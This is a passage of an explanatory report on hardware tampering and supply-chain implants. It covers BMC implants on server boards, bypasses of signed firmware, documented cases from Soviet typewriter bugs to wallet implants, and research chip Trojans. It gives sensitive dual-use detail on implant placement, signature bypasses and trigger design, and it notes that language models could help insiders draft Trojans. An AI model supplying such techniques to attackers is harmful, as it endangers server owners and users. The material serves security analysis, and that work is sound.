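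Elkins's chip was about 5 millimetres square, larger than a grain of rice. He could have used a smaller one but found this one easier to program, according to HotHardware's *Spy Chips, The New Security Threat That's Planted Like Tiny Hardware Bugs*. His attack was on a firewall and didn't involve a BMC, so it is only indirect evidence about Supermicro boards. But Hudson found a similar weakness on another manufacturer's server board, where anyone connected to the BMC's serial port could get full control without a password. An implant there would avoid the difficult timing and power problems that Hudson had to solve.

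Nicolas Oberli of Kudelski Security studied what an implant connected to a server's management wiring could do. He had no motherboard with a BMC, so he used an ordinary Intel network card with a similar management connection. Hackaday reports that he sent network messages through this connection and intercepted an incoming one. A monitoring program on the host computer detected none of this traffic. Oberli used a visible test board and did not present the setup as a practical attack, though he thought a small microcontroller could do the same.

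### Objections to the chip

In the October 2018 letter to customers, Supermicro's chief executive argued that an outsider could hardly install and power a chip that communicated with the BMC, because they would lack "pin-to-pin knowledge" of the secret board design. Hudson answered that the flash chips are standard parts with public data sheets, and that his prototype needed only one of their data connections. The prototype also ran without a separate power supply. An implant with more pins could draw more power and change data more freely, but connecting those pins would require more changes to the board.

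A hardware engineer commented on Markettos's post that a part in the empty position Bloomberg showed might not touch any of the necessary wires. If it did, it and the real flash chip would send signals on the same data wire at the same time. Markettos agreed that the attacker would have to alter the board's layout or add conspicuous wires, but he thought the implant could solve the signal conflict by driving the wire with a stronger current. Hudson's design avoids the conflict because all the data passes through the implant.

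Firmware updates and new board versions could also disable an implant. For example, a recent update for one Supermicro board moved the core of the BMC's operating system to a different address (Ivanov, 2026, *Have you patched?*, a report for the firmware-security firm Binarly). An implant designed to find it at the old address might corrupt the wrong data or do nothing. Hudson's implant finds the settings area by a marker in the data, so it could still work after a simple move, but probably not after a change of format. A spy agency could test an implant on each version it expected to encounter, but preparing for future versions would be harder.

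Outgoing traffic is a more serious problem for an attacker. Wood thought it was probably the easiest way to detect such an attack, and that the large companies Bloomberg named would have caught it immediately. A cluster administrator who replied to Markettos said that a well-run data centre puts its BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet. Markettos answered that some sites might not block outgoing connections, and that a BMC may be able to use the server's main network card instead.

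An attacker can also keep the implant silent until it receives a chosen message. Wood recalled that researchers had shown this in 2012 with a hard drive's controller. Hudson suggested using the BMC to put malicious code on the main processor, where the code could hide stolen data in the server's normal traffic. These methods make detection harder, but the data still has to leave through equipment that the owner may be monitoring. They work better on a few machines than on many. FitzPatrick said that everyone would notice if ten million altered boards contacted the same server, and that he had no solution for this.

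### What signed firmware changes

A manufacturer can protect firmware with a digital signature. It calculates a short fingerprint of the firmware, called a hash, and signs the hash with a secret key. Before running the firmware, the BMC recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. If an implant has changed even one bit, the check fails and the BMC should not start. According to Wood, the ASPEED BMC chips that Supermicro used in 2018 did not perform this check at start-up.

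The check can fail if the BMC reads the flash chip twice, once to verify the firmware and again to run it. An implant could let the genuine data through the first time and change it the second time. Wood said NCC Group had built tools that do this. A BMC can prevent this by copying the firmware into its own memory, checking the copy and running only that.

Signatures also don't protect the settings area, because owners need to change their settings and the manufacturer can't sign every version. In the discussion after his talk, Hudson said that his attack would therefore work just as well on a BMC with signed firmware. An engineer could prevent the attack by making the BMC never run anything in the settings area as a program.

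A root of trust is a component that is assumed to be correct and that checks the rest of the machine at start-up. Google's Titan chip, for example, checks the contents of the flash chip before the server starts. A root of trust that reads the flash chip directly will miss an implant further along the wire to the BMC, because it reads the firmware before the implant alters it. A check inside the BMC avoids this problem because it examines the data after it has passed the implant.

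### Why an attacker may not need a chip

FitzPatrick judged that an attacker could do most of what Bloomberg described by rewriting the BMC's firmware instead of adding a chip, just as stealthily and at far lower cost. A month before Bloomberg's article, the security firm Eclypsium announced that attackers could take full control of Supermicro BMCs from the X8 to X11 generations using software alone, according to Firmware Security's *Eclypsium research on Supermicro BMC Redfish vulnerability* (2018).

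A chip still has two advantages against a careful owner. As Markettos and Wood pointed out, it can survive firmware updates, and it doesn't show up when an auditor compares the flash chip's contents with a clean copy.

Supermicro later added signature checks to its BMC updates, but researchers repeatedly found ways around them. NVIDIA's security team found the first flaw, catalogued as CVE-2024-10237, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explained that each update file contained a table of the regions the signature covered, and the BMC relied on that table when it calculated the hash. An attacker could move the genuine code to an unused part of the file, change the table to point there and put malicious code in the original place. The hash still matched because the BMC calculated it from the genuine code in its new location.

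Binarly bypassed Supermicro's first fix and found a similar flaw in another product, then bypassed the fixes for both. Supermicro released new patches in January 2026, after more than a year and three rounds of repairs. One of the affected boards had a root of trust, but it checked only the program that loads the BMC's operating system, so Binarly's altered operating system ran even with it switched on.

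Ivanov concluded that the January patches fixed the update flaws but left two weaknesses. Supermicro had kept the same signing keys, and on one board the new checks ran inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an intruder with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

Supermicro said an attacker would need high-level privileges to exploit these flaws, and rated their severity at 7.2 out of 10. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* suggests that an attacker could instead trick an administrator into installing a malicious update. In January 2026, the US cyber agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of one of the two latest flaws, according to MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. Someone who intercepted a server during shipping might not need the update process, since physical access can let them write directly to the flash chip.

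Attackers have, however, exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software from the American firm AMI. The flaw lets a remote attacker get past the login. In June 2025, CISA (2025) added it to a list of flaws with evidence of active exploitation, the first BMC flaw to appear there, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA did not name the attackers or their victims, and the listing does not show whether anyone used the flaw to install malicious firmware.

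There is separate evidence that attackers have used malicious BMC firmware. Moore lists iLOBleed, which researchers found in HPE servers in 2021. It survived reinstallation of the server's operating system and faked firmware upgrades, so an owner could believe that one had removed it.

Many BMCs are still easy to reach. Moore's 2026 scan found 82,455 on the public internet, where a well-run data centre should have none. He also found new flaws in several manufacturers' products. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from runZero, the security company behind the study, lists Supermicro among the affected makers. Moore estimated that an attacker could take control of 23 per cent of the remote-management devices in his internet scan without a password, compared with 2 per cent using only previously known flaws. In a sample from companies' internal networks, the new flaws raised the share from 8 to 29 per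 cent.

Binarly warns that malicious firmware could remain on an AI server after a cloud provider prepares it for the next customer, and might then expose that customer's data and models. Binarly sells tools for finding such firmware, so it has a commercial interest in the warning. But the risk arises because the firmware is stored on the BMC's flash chip, which reinstalling the main operating system doesn't overwrite.

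### What this means for the 2018 reports

Hudson's prototype undermines Supermicro's claim that the attack was practically impossible, but it is not evidence that anyone carried it out. Hudson and Wood both concluded that the attack was technically possible, but said they did not know whether it had happened.

The easiest version to build also differs from the one Bloomberg described. Hudson said someone with the finished board and the right soldering iron could replace the resistor in seconds. That suits interdiction, in which the attacker intercepts a particular shipment. Bloomberg instead reported that factories had changed the boards' design. Hudson agreed with Supermicro that a factory attack would be very difficult, especially if the attacker wanted to target only a few customers. An X-ray can distinguish a chip from a resistor. If the attacker also changed the design files to get past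 the factory's other tests, Hudson expected Supermicro to notice in its own spot checks.

Hudson was impressed that Bloomberg's animation put the chip exactly where he would have put one, and took this as a sign that experts had reviewed the article. FitzPatrick suspected that the article drew on his own hypothetical examples, and his post fits that suspicion. It includes advice he said he wrote in September 2017, after seeing a photograph of a server motherboard. He suggested rewriting the BMC's firmware first, then the server's start-up firmware, and only then soldering on a part that changed the data from the flash chip. To make an implant less obvious, he recommended putting it in an empty chip position on the board, the kind of place where the animation later showed one.

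## Which cases of hardware tampering are known to have happened?

Governments and thieves have tampered with typewriters, network equipment, pagers, radios and cryptocurrency wallets before the devices reached their owners. None of the cases below involved an AI server, but the evidence for them is much stronger than for the Supermicro reports because it includes altered devices, an attacker's own documents, or undisputed explosions.

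### Soviet bugs in American typewriters

Starting in 1976, Soviet intelligence bugged 16 IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) recounts how the NSA found the bugs in 1984 through Project GUNMAN. Maneki was a senior historian at the NSA, which published the work.

When a typist presses a key on a Selectric, metal arms turn and tilt a ball embossed with characters to the right one. Soviet technicians replaced six arms in each machine with copies that had a strong magnet in the tip, and hid sensors and a transmitter inside a metal bar that ran the length of the typewriter. Each character moved the arms in its own pattern. The implant read this pattern from the magnets, converted it to a four-bit code, and stored up to eight codes before sending them by radio to a nearby listening post. Four bits allow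 only 16 codes, fewer than the 26 letters of the alphabet, so the Soviets probably had to work out some letters from context. The implant also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball doesn't move for them.

Encryption did not protect the text because the implant captured it as the secretary typed. Many of the NSA's searchers had expected to find a bug in a cipher machine instead.

According to Maneki, Soviet agents most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs officials held the typewriters, which would make this a case of interdiction. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could do the work in half an hour. The altered typewriters left for the Soviet Union on at least six dates between October 1976 and January 1984. Later versions of the implant ran on mains power instead of batteries. The embassy needed about 250 Selectrics, and the NSA found implants in only 13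 of those in Moscow.

The Americans missed the bugs for nearly eight years. The implants transmitted in very short bursts, in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, and the inspectors' old equipment did not pick out the signals. The Soviets could also switch the implants off remotely during an inspection. In 1978 a technician examined some typewriters, but he X-rayed only the motor and power parts because he assumed any implant would draw power there. Most of the implants in Moscow at that time ran on batteries, and he found nothing.

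A tip from an ally led to the discovery. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, identifies the ally as France, whose intelligence service had found a bug in a teleprinter at its own Moscow embassy in January 1983. The NSA then replaced the US embassy's electronic equipment and shipped about 11 tons of material home to examine. On 23 July 1984, after weeks of searching, a technician noticed an extra coil on one typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside the metal bar. The next morning, his colleagues argued about whether the circuits were just a memory unit, which some typewriters had. The technician said he was lucky to spot the bug, because after so many X-rays he could easily have missed it.

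The evidence that the typewriters were bugged is unusually strong. NSA engineers took bugged and clean typewriters apart side by side, and the agency later exhibited the bar in its museum. Maneki was writing for the NSA, which made the discovery, but she also records the inspectors' mistakes. The damage is much less certain because the FBI could not establish where the bugged typewriters had been or who had used them, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

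The NSA feared that the Soviets would tamper with the replacements too. Its staff X-rayed each item before shipping, sealed the equipment in plastic bags that nobody in the Soviet Union could copy, and put light sensors in the trailers to record when someone opened a door.

### Network equipment intercepted by the NSA

By 2010 the NSA was intercepting shipments of computer hardware. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article by the head of an NSA department, describes the procedure. The agency diverted servers and routers on their way to a target and took them to a secret location, where staff installed "beacon implants", repacked the goods and sent them on. Once the device is in use, the beacon contacts the attacker and so provides a way in. The department head called these "some of the most productive operations" of the agency's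 hacking unit, because they gave it access to networks that were otherwise hard to enter.

The article became public in May 2014 in a book by the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who had received documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. It includes a photograph of staff opening a package, which Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identifies as a shipment of Cisco equipment. According to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015), the German magazine Der Spiegel published a more complete version in January 2015. In one example, a beacon first contacted the NSA several months after the interception, and the agency used it to explore the buyer's network. The fuller version identifies the buyer as Syria's state telecommunications company.

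In December 2013, Der Spiegel published an NSA catalogue of about 50 surveillance products, several of them for servers. DEITYBOUNCE hid in the start-up firmware of Dell PowerEdge machines. GODSURGE used a hardware implant on a debugging connector of Dell motherboards and was meant to be installed through interdiction. Installers had to remove the motherboard and add components that Dell had left off. COTTONMOUTH-I hid a radio implant in a USB plug and cost about $1 million for 50 units. The catalogue is good evidence that the NSA had built such tools, but it doesn't show how many servers contained them.

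The 2010 article also doesn't specify whether the beacons were hardware implants or altered firmware. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the document gave no details about specific Cisco products or the methods of interdiction and implantation. The interdiction is therefore well documented, but there is no proof that the NSA added a chip to a Cisco router. The evidence comes from the attacker's own description and photographs. No buyer appears to have publicly identified one of the altered machines.

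Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and the company began sending some equipment to decoy addresses. This can help when interceptors choose packages by destination, but not when they learn about the order in another way. US authorities have continued to use their access to shipments, and have reportedly hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers.

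### The exploding pagers and radios

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. Lebanese health officials soon counted at least 37 dead, including two children, and about 3,000 wounded. In November 2024, a spokesman for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation.

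The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said that BAC Consulting, a firm in Budapest, had made them under licence, but the Hungarian government said that BAC had no factory in Hungary. The Washington Post reported in October 2024, citing officials, that the pagers came from Israel, where the foreign intelligence service Mossad oversaw their assembly. Mossad therefore supplied the altered product itself, using other companies to conceal its origin, and did not need to bribe a factory or intercept a shipment.

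In October 2024, Reuters described the explosive payload in the pagers, based on photographs and a Lebanese source who knew the devices. The battery pack held a thin sheet of about six grams of plastic explosive between two ordinary battery cells, with a strip of flammable material to set it off and no conventional metal detonator. A message sent to the pagers triggered the explosive. The battery still powered the pager, so a user who switched it on would find nothing wrong.

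According to Reuters' sources, Hezbollah checked the pagers with airport security scanners after they arrived in February 2024, and no alarm sounded. The scanners were probably not good at detecting a thin sheet of explosive inside a working battery. Some users noticed that the battery drained faster than expected, but Hezbollah kept handing out the pagers until the day before the attack.

The Post reported that Mossad began getting the radios into Lebanon in 2015, long before the pagers, and used them for years to listen to Hezbollah's conversations. Two former Mossad agents, appearing in disguise, told the American programme *60 Minutes* in December 2024 that Hezbollah had bought more than 16,000 radios and about 5,000 pagers. The explosions and the Israeli admission leave no reasonable doubt that the devices were tampered with. The account of the front companies and the production line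 is less certain, because it depends heavily on unnamed officials and on agents with an interest in making their service look clever.

### Implants in cryptocurrency wallets

In 2026, researchers and manufacturers found implants in hardware wallets from two leading makers, Ledger of France and Trezor of the Czech Republic. A hardware wallet is a device that stores the secret keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. The implants stole the recovery phrase, usually 12 to 24 words, which the wallet displays during set-up so that the owner can recreate the keys if the device breaks. Anyone who learns the phrase can take the cryptocurrency without touching the wallet.

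The American hardware hacker Joe Grand took apart an early example of a tampered Ledger Nano X, a cryptocurrency wallet. Grand (2026), in *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, traces the first sign of the implant to a Reddit post from August 2025. The attacker had fitted a smaller battery to make room for a microcontroller, a mobile-phone modem, an antenna and an embedded SIM (eSIM), the chip that identifies a device to a mobile network. The attacker also changed the battery circuit so that the wallet always reported a full charge, which hid the loss of capacity.

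The microcontroller read the data going from the wallet's protected chip, its Secure Element, to the screen. This data travelled over SPI, the same simple type of connection that Hudson attacked on a server board. Hudson's implant had to change data at the right moment, but this one only had to read it. Its firmware, which fit in 32 kilobytes of storage, contained the shapes of the letters *a* to *z* as they appeared on the screen. It compared these shapes with the passing data to recognise the words, which the modem then sent out over the 4G network.

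The attack became widely known after a coordinated theft in October 2026. Many of the victims had bought their wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorised Ledger reseller in Southeast Asia. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) cites the research company Bitquery's estimate that $102 million was stolen from about 315 accounts. *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (Zorz, 2026) puts the total at $93 million, and *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (The Block, 2026) puts it at more than $86 million. Ledger said it had not fully verified any of the figures.

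On 13 October, according to The Block, Ledger's security team confirmed that the implant captured the 24-word phrase during set-up and sent it out over a mobile network. It did not alter the Secure Element, the operating system or any transaction. An altered wallet could therefore still pass Ledger's "Genuine Check", an automatic authenticity test. The check examined the original chip, and according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $93 million crypto hardware-wallet supply chain attack*, the implant sat entirely outside it.

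Trezor had removed CryptoBilis from its list of resellers as a precaution. "There is not a single piece of evidence that Trezor devices have been compromised," its chief commercial officer, Danny Sanders, wrote to partners in October. On 28 October a customer reported an extra circuit board in a Trezor Safe 5 wallet bought from CryptoBilis in August. Trezor had not yet received the device, but it interviewed the customer by video and issued a public warning two days after the report. By then it had examined four other wallets from CryptoBilis and found them clean, according to The Block's *Trezor reports suspected hardware implant in Safe 5 sold by CryptoBilis* (2026).

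By mid-November Trezor had confirmed implants in three Safe 5 wallets, one in its laboratory and two from photographs that the owners had sent. Clubic's *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor* describes the implant as a board between the wallet's main board and its screen. The implant recognised the recovery phrase when the owner created or restored a wallet, and could also capture an additional password shown on the screen. It encrypted the stolen data before sending it to the attackers' server. If it had no mobile connection, it saved the data and tried again later.

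Trezor released firmware on 11 November that stops the known implants from reading the sensitive data, even if they remain in the device. The update can't help owners whose recovery phrase the attackers already have, so Trezor told CryptoBilis customers to move their money to a wallet with a new phrase. It offered replacements to everyone who had bought from CryptoBilis since March 2026, and cut its reseller network by about 80 per cent. No Trezor customer had reported a loss. But unwire.hk's *正品 Trezor 硬件錢包被做手腳 3 部 Safe 5 經授權商售出可偷恢復詞* (2026) points out that Trezor can't see its customers' balances, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody lost money.

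Ledger asked CryptoBilis to stop selling, began a review of its reseller controls and tamper protection, and reminded resellers never to resell returned products. Ledger had known about an earlier version of the implant for months. According to Zetter, Grand told the company in March, after finding implants in several wallets from short-lived, unauthorised online sellers. The advice to buy only from authorised resellers would have protected those customers but not those of CryptoBilis.

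Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or established where they altered the wallets. Ledger suggested that some resellers might have bought stock from illegitimate sources or resold returned devices. A German customer who uses the name Johannes says he bought two altered Ledgers at different branches of the electronics chain MediaMarkt. He disputes Ledger's explanation for these two devices and says a shop employee told him they were new. MediaMarkt stopped selling Ledger products, though as of 13 October nobody had independently verified his claims. If they are correct, the attackers had access to more than one reseller's stock.

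Despite these gaps, the evidence for the implants is excellent. Grand published photographs and technical details of the parts, and both manufacturers confirmed tampering in their products even though the news was bad for business.

### Who noticed, and when

| Case | Who did it | Where the attackers gained access | Known scale | How the tampering came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters | Soviet intelligence | In transit, probably at customs | 16 machines | An ally's tip and an X-ray search, after nearly eight years |
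| Network equipment | NSA | In transit | Unknown | Leaked documents |
| Pagers and radios | Mossad | At production, with sales through front companies | About 5,000 pagers and reportedly more than 16,000 radios | The explosions, after months for the pagers and up to nine years for the radios |
| Wallets | Unknown | Somewhere before the final sale | Three confirmed Trezors and an unknown number of Ledgers | Owners opened devices; thefts led to a wider search |

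Routine checks on delivery exposed none of these operations. The embassy search was the most systematic, but it began only after the French warning. The wallet owners could tell more easily than the embassy that something was wrong, because their money was missing. Copying documents or an AI model leaves the original in place, so the victim may have no reason to open the machine.

The attackers also avoided the hardest technical problems, since none of the implants whose workings are public required a change inside the main processor or security chip. The typewriter and wallet implants read information where people had to enter or see it in plain form, and Mossad put its explosive in a battery. The NSA's catalogue included more intrusive tools for servers, but these also used existing firmware and connectors.

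How the attackers got access to the hardware depended on whom they were targeting. Interdiction suited the Soviets and the NSA because they could pick out machines on their way to a known target. Mossad wanted to reach thousands of people in one organisation, so it sold the organisation a whole product line. The wallet thieves could profit from almost any buyer, so a busy reseller was more useful to them than a single intercepted parcel.

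### Has anyone added implants to servers in volume at a factory?

No public, independently checked case shows that anyone has corrupted production at an established server manufacturer. The pagers come closest in scale, but Mossad arranged their production itself. The newer wallet implants may also come from a production line. *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Mark Karpelès, a former cryptocurrency executive who has examined altered wallets, noticed that early implants looked handmade while recent ones appeared to be manufactured to order. Even if he is right, someone could have ordered the implants in bulk and fitted them to finished wallets in a small workshop.

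As with the Supermicro reports, the absence of a public discovery is stronger evidence against a large operation than against a small one. Suppose that each altered server has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being opened by someone who recognises the implant and tells the public. If an attacker alters 16 servers, the same as the number of bugged typewriters, the chance of a public discovery within eight years is about 1.3 per cent, but with 100,000 servers it is more than 99.9 per cent in the first year. The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an assumption, and it would be lower for a well-disguised implant.

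Secrecy weakens the inference further. The NSA told very few people about the typewriters in 1984, and the public learned of them the following March only because someone leaked the story to CBS News. The Trezor case is also a reason for caution, because customers had already bought at least three altered devices when Sanders correctly said in October that he had no evidence of any. The lack of a public case is therefore good evidence against implants in tens of thousands of servers, but very little evidence against implants in a dozen.

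## How can malicious circuitry be hidden inside a chip?

Someone with access to a chip's design or production can hide a hardware Trojan inside it. Researchers have done this by adding logic to the design, by changing the chemical treatment of existing transistors, and by fitting a tiny analogue circuit into an empty spot on the finished layout. All three demonstrations used circuits far simpler than an AI accelerator, and the attackers in the documented cases did not tamper with the main processors or security chips.

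### Extra logic in the design

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues described two Trojans they had added to Leon3, an open-source processor. They edited the processor's description, which is text much like a computer program. They then loaded the result onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture, and ran Linux on it.

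A processor normally stops ordinary programs from reading or changing the operating system's memory. The smaller Trojan switches off this protection when a particular sequence of bytes passes through the processor. Any program an attacker runs on the machine can send those bytes, even if it has no special rights. The program then finds the record of its own privileges in the operating system's memory and changes it to give itself full control. This Trojan added 959 logic gates to a processor that had about 1.8 million, an increase of 0.05 per cent.

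An attacker can activate the larger Trojan, which adds 1,341 gates, without first running a program on the machine. The Trojan gives the processor a "shadow mode", in which hidden instructions run from a reserved part of the cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. The attacker sends the machine an unrequested network packet. The operating system has to read the packet before discarding it, which brings the trigger bytes into the processor. The Trojan then loads the rest of the packet as hidden firmware. In the demonstration, this firmware made the login program accept the password "letmein" for every account, including the administrator's, and removed itself after a successful login.

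The attack was hard to notice from the machine's speed. Logging in through the Trojan and stealing the password file slowed other programs by 1.34 per cent on average, compared with 1.32 per cent for an intruder who already had the real password. But keeping the shadow mode active all the time slowed them by 13 per cent.

King and colleagues compared their Trojans with an earlier one from IBM, which used 406 gates and could only leak keys from one kind of encryption circuit. Theirs were two to three times as large but could support almost any attack, because the attacker supplies the details later as software. They ran the login attack on the FPGA but tested another attack, which stole users' passwords, only in a simulator. Their work is good evidence that so little logic can take over a computer, but they did not have the processor manufactured as its own chip.

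### Why testing rarely sets off a trigger

Both of these Trojans would be useless to an attacker if they activated during the manufacturer's tests. If testers feed a billion random inputs per second into a chip, a 24-bit trigger, which responds to one value out of 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), fires by chance about every 17 milliseconds. The 64-bit trigger described earlier fires by chance about once in 585 years.

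The average wait for an *n*-bit trigger is 2ⁿ/10⁹ seconds, so every additional bit doubles it. A 32-bit trigger would fire after about four seconds and a 48-bit trigger after a little more than three days. A year of testing would have only about a 1 in 585 chance of setting off the 64-bit trigger. The attacker knows the right value, so a longer trigger takes almost no extra time to send.

A longer trigger needs more gates if the circuit compares all the bits at once. Attackers can save gates by splitting the trigger into steps. Eight particular bytes in a row are as rare as one particular 64-bit number, since (2⁸)⁸ = 2⁶⁴, but the circuit only has to compare one byte at a time and count how many it has matched. King's team used a small circuit of this kind and pointed out that the sequence could be as long as the attacker liked.

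Real data isn't random, so an attacker also has to avoid trigger sequences that appear in ordinary files or programs. Even a long trigger could go off by accident if it matched the opening bytes of a common image format.

Testers can't check every state a chip can be in. King and colleagues calculated that a modest processor, with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of cache, has at least 2^655,872 possible internal states. Manufacturers therefore run a limited set of tests, chosen to find accidental defects. Software generates these tests from the official design to exercise as many of its gates as possible. If someone adds a Trojan after the design is finished, the software creates no tests for the Trojan's gates because they aren't in the design.

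### Changed doping in existing transistors

Chip factories add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it carries current. This process, called doping, produces two types of material, *n* and *p*. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that swapping the two types in a few places can change what a circuit does without adding any transistors or wires.

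A simple example is an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. One of its transistors connects the output to the supply voltage, which represents 1, and another connects it to ground, which represents 0. Normally only one of them conducts at a time. With the wrong doping, the supply-side transistor becomes a permanent connection and the ground-side transistor loses its link to ground. The inverter then always outputs 1, but its wires and the outlines of its transistors are unchanged.

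The team applied this method to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers as encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the encrypted data. The last stage of the generator works as follows:

*r* = AES*ₖ*(*c*)

Here *r* is the 128-bit random number, *c* is a changing 128-bit value, *k* is a changing 128-bit key, and AES is a standard encryption method. Someone trying to guess *r* faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities. The Trojan fixes all of *k* and all but *n* bits of *c* at values the attacker has chosen, so the attacker has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try. If *n* is 32, a computer making a billion guesses per second could try all 4.3 billion or so in about four seconds. The numbers still look random to everyone else because AES turns even very similar inputs into outputs that look unrelated.

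Each bit of *k* and *c* is stored in its own circuit, called a flip-flop. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), an extended version of the paper, reports that the Trojan alters 4 of the 32 transistors in every flip-flop it freezes. With *n* = 32, it freezes 224 flip-flops, so it alters 896 transistors.

This Trojan is always on. It doesn't need a trigger, because testers have no correct value to compare a random number with. The exception is the self-test that the generator runs every time it starts, which feeds in known data and checks a 32-bit checksum of the results. The frozen bits would normally make the checksum wrong, but the attacker can simulate the test in advance and search for frozen values that give the right one, which takes a few billion attempts. With *n* = 32, the altered generator also passed every test in a NIST suite of statistical tests for randomness.

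Becker's team also changed the doping in two gates of an encryption circuit so that the gates drew extra power for certain data. The circuit still gave correct results, but someone who measured its power use and knew what to look for could work out the secret key. This attack requires physical access to the machine or a way to measure its power use remotely.

The evidence for both Trojans comes from chip layouts and simulations, since the team did not report manufacturing either one. They argued that the method was practical because some companies already use unusual doping to stop competitors from copying their chips. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) later showed that an electron microscope or a focused ion beam could distinguish the doping types in a chip that used the same principle, so the team was too confident in believing that the change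 would be almost impossible to see.

### A capacitor that charges until it fires

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a Trojan with an analogue trigger. It responds when a normally quiet wire inside the processor switches on and off many times in quick succession, rather than by recognising a number.

The trigger's main part is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Each time the wire switches on, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and some of it leaks away between switches. The capacitor stays nearly empty unless the wire switches often enough for charge to arrive faster than it leaks out. Once the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold, the Trojan changes the bit that determines whether the running program has full control of the processor.

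Each switch raises the capacitor's voltage by

Δ*V* = *C*ᵤ(*V*ₛ − *V*₀) / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₘ)

where *C*ₘ is the size of the main capacitor, *C*ᵤ is the size of a smaller one that delivers the charge, *V*ₛ is the supply voltage, and *V*₀ is the voltage already on the main capacitor. The steps shrink as the capacitor fills. For example, if *C*ᵤ is one ninth of *C*ₘ, the first switch adds 10 per cent of the supply voltage, the next adds 9 per cent, and so on. Without leakage, the voltage would pass half the supply voltage on the seventh switch.

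The researchers chose a wire that signals a division by zero in the OR1200, an open-source processor. Ordinary programs rarely divide by zero, but an attacker can write an unprivileged program that does it hundreds of times in a row. The program can then check whether the attack worked by reading a register whose full contents are visible only to privileged programs.

Unlike the other two teams, Yang and colleagues had their processor manufactured, using a 65-nanometre process. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and five ordinary test programs never set it off. The trigger fired after an average of 7.4 switches at the fastest switching rate and 11.6 at about a tenth of that rate, though at the slower rate it did not fire at all on two of the ten chips. The trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about the size of one of the larger ready-made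 cells that designers use to build chips, and the Trojan takes up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. A digital version of the same attack needed 91 cells.

A trigger on a single wire could still go off by accident, for example in a faulty program that keeps dividing by zero. The researchers therefore also built a two-stage version, which fires only after two wires have both been busy. The wires signal two kinds of division, one for numbers that can be negative and one for numbers that can't, and normal programs rarely alternate rapidly between them. Because charge leaks faster in a warm chip, an attacker could also tune the trigger to work only in the cold.

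Yang's team tested its own design, so it knew which wire to tap and which bit to change. An attacker at a foundry would have to work these out from the layout alone. The team argued that standard software can convert a layout back into a diagram of gates, and that simulation can then identify suitable wires. The team found the right flip-flop this way in a diagram with no meaningful names. The same search would be much harder on a server processor, which is far more complex than the OR1200.

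### Who would have to cooperate

| Kind of Trojan | Size of the change | Evidence | Who could insert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logic (King and colleagues) | 959 or 1,341 added gates | FPGA, with one attack only in simulation | An engineer at the designer, a supplier of circuit blocks, or a toolmaker |
| Changed doping (Becker and colleagues) | 896 altered transistors for *n* = 32, none added | Layout and simulation | Foundry staff who can change the doping patterns |
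| Analogue trigger (Yang and colleagues) | About one cell, plus a small gate | Ten manufactured chips | Foundry staff, or the firm that prepares the layout |

Extra logic is the easiest of these to write, but it has to get past the designer's reviews and simulations. Foundry staff act after most of those checks, so fewer people have a chance to notice the change. Becker and colleagues doubted that a foundry could find the space and wiring to add gates, but three years later Yang's team fitted a Trojan into a layout that was already 80 per cent full. Foundry staff would still benefit from an accomplice at the design firm who could tell them where to put the Trojan.

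The attacker also needs a way to use the Trojan once the chip is in service. King's login attack requires a network packet to reach the machine, which a firewall might prevent. A2 requires the attacker to run a program on the processor, which is easy on a server that rents computing time to the public. An attacker can exploit the weakened random-number generator without any contact with the machine, using only a copy of the data the machine encrypts.

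Language models may reduce the skill needed for some of this work. King's larger Trojan took only 117 extra lines of design code, and a model that can write such code could plausibly draft a similar change. Researchers were already automating Trojan insertion before language models became widely used (*Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning*, 2022). A model might also help someone at a foundry identify the right wires in an unlabelled layout.

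It is less clear how much a language model would help with the analogue trigger. The hardest part for Yang's team was balancing several tiny leakage currents so that the circuit worked in every chip. A model also can't give an outsider access to a chip designer's files or a foundry's masks, the patterns used to make the chip. It would therefore help most where an insider has access but lacks the expertise to design a Trojan.

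### The disputed backdoor in an Actel chip

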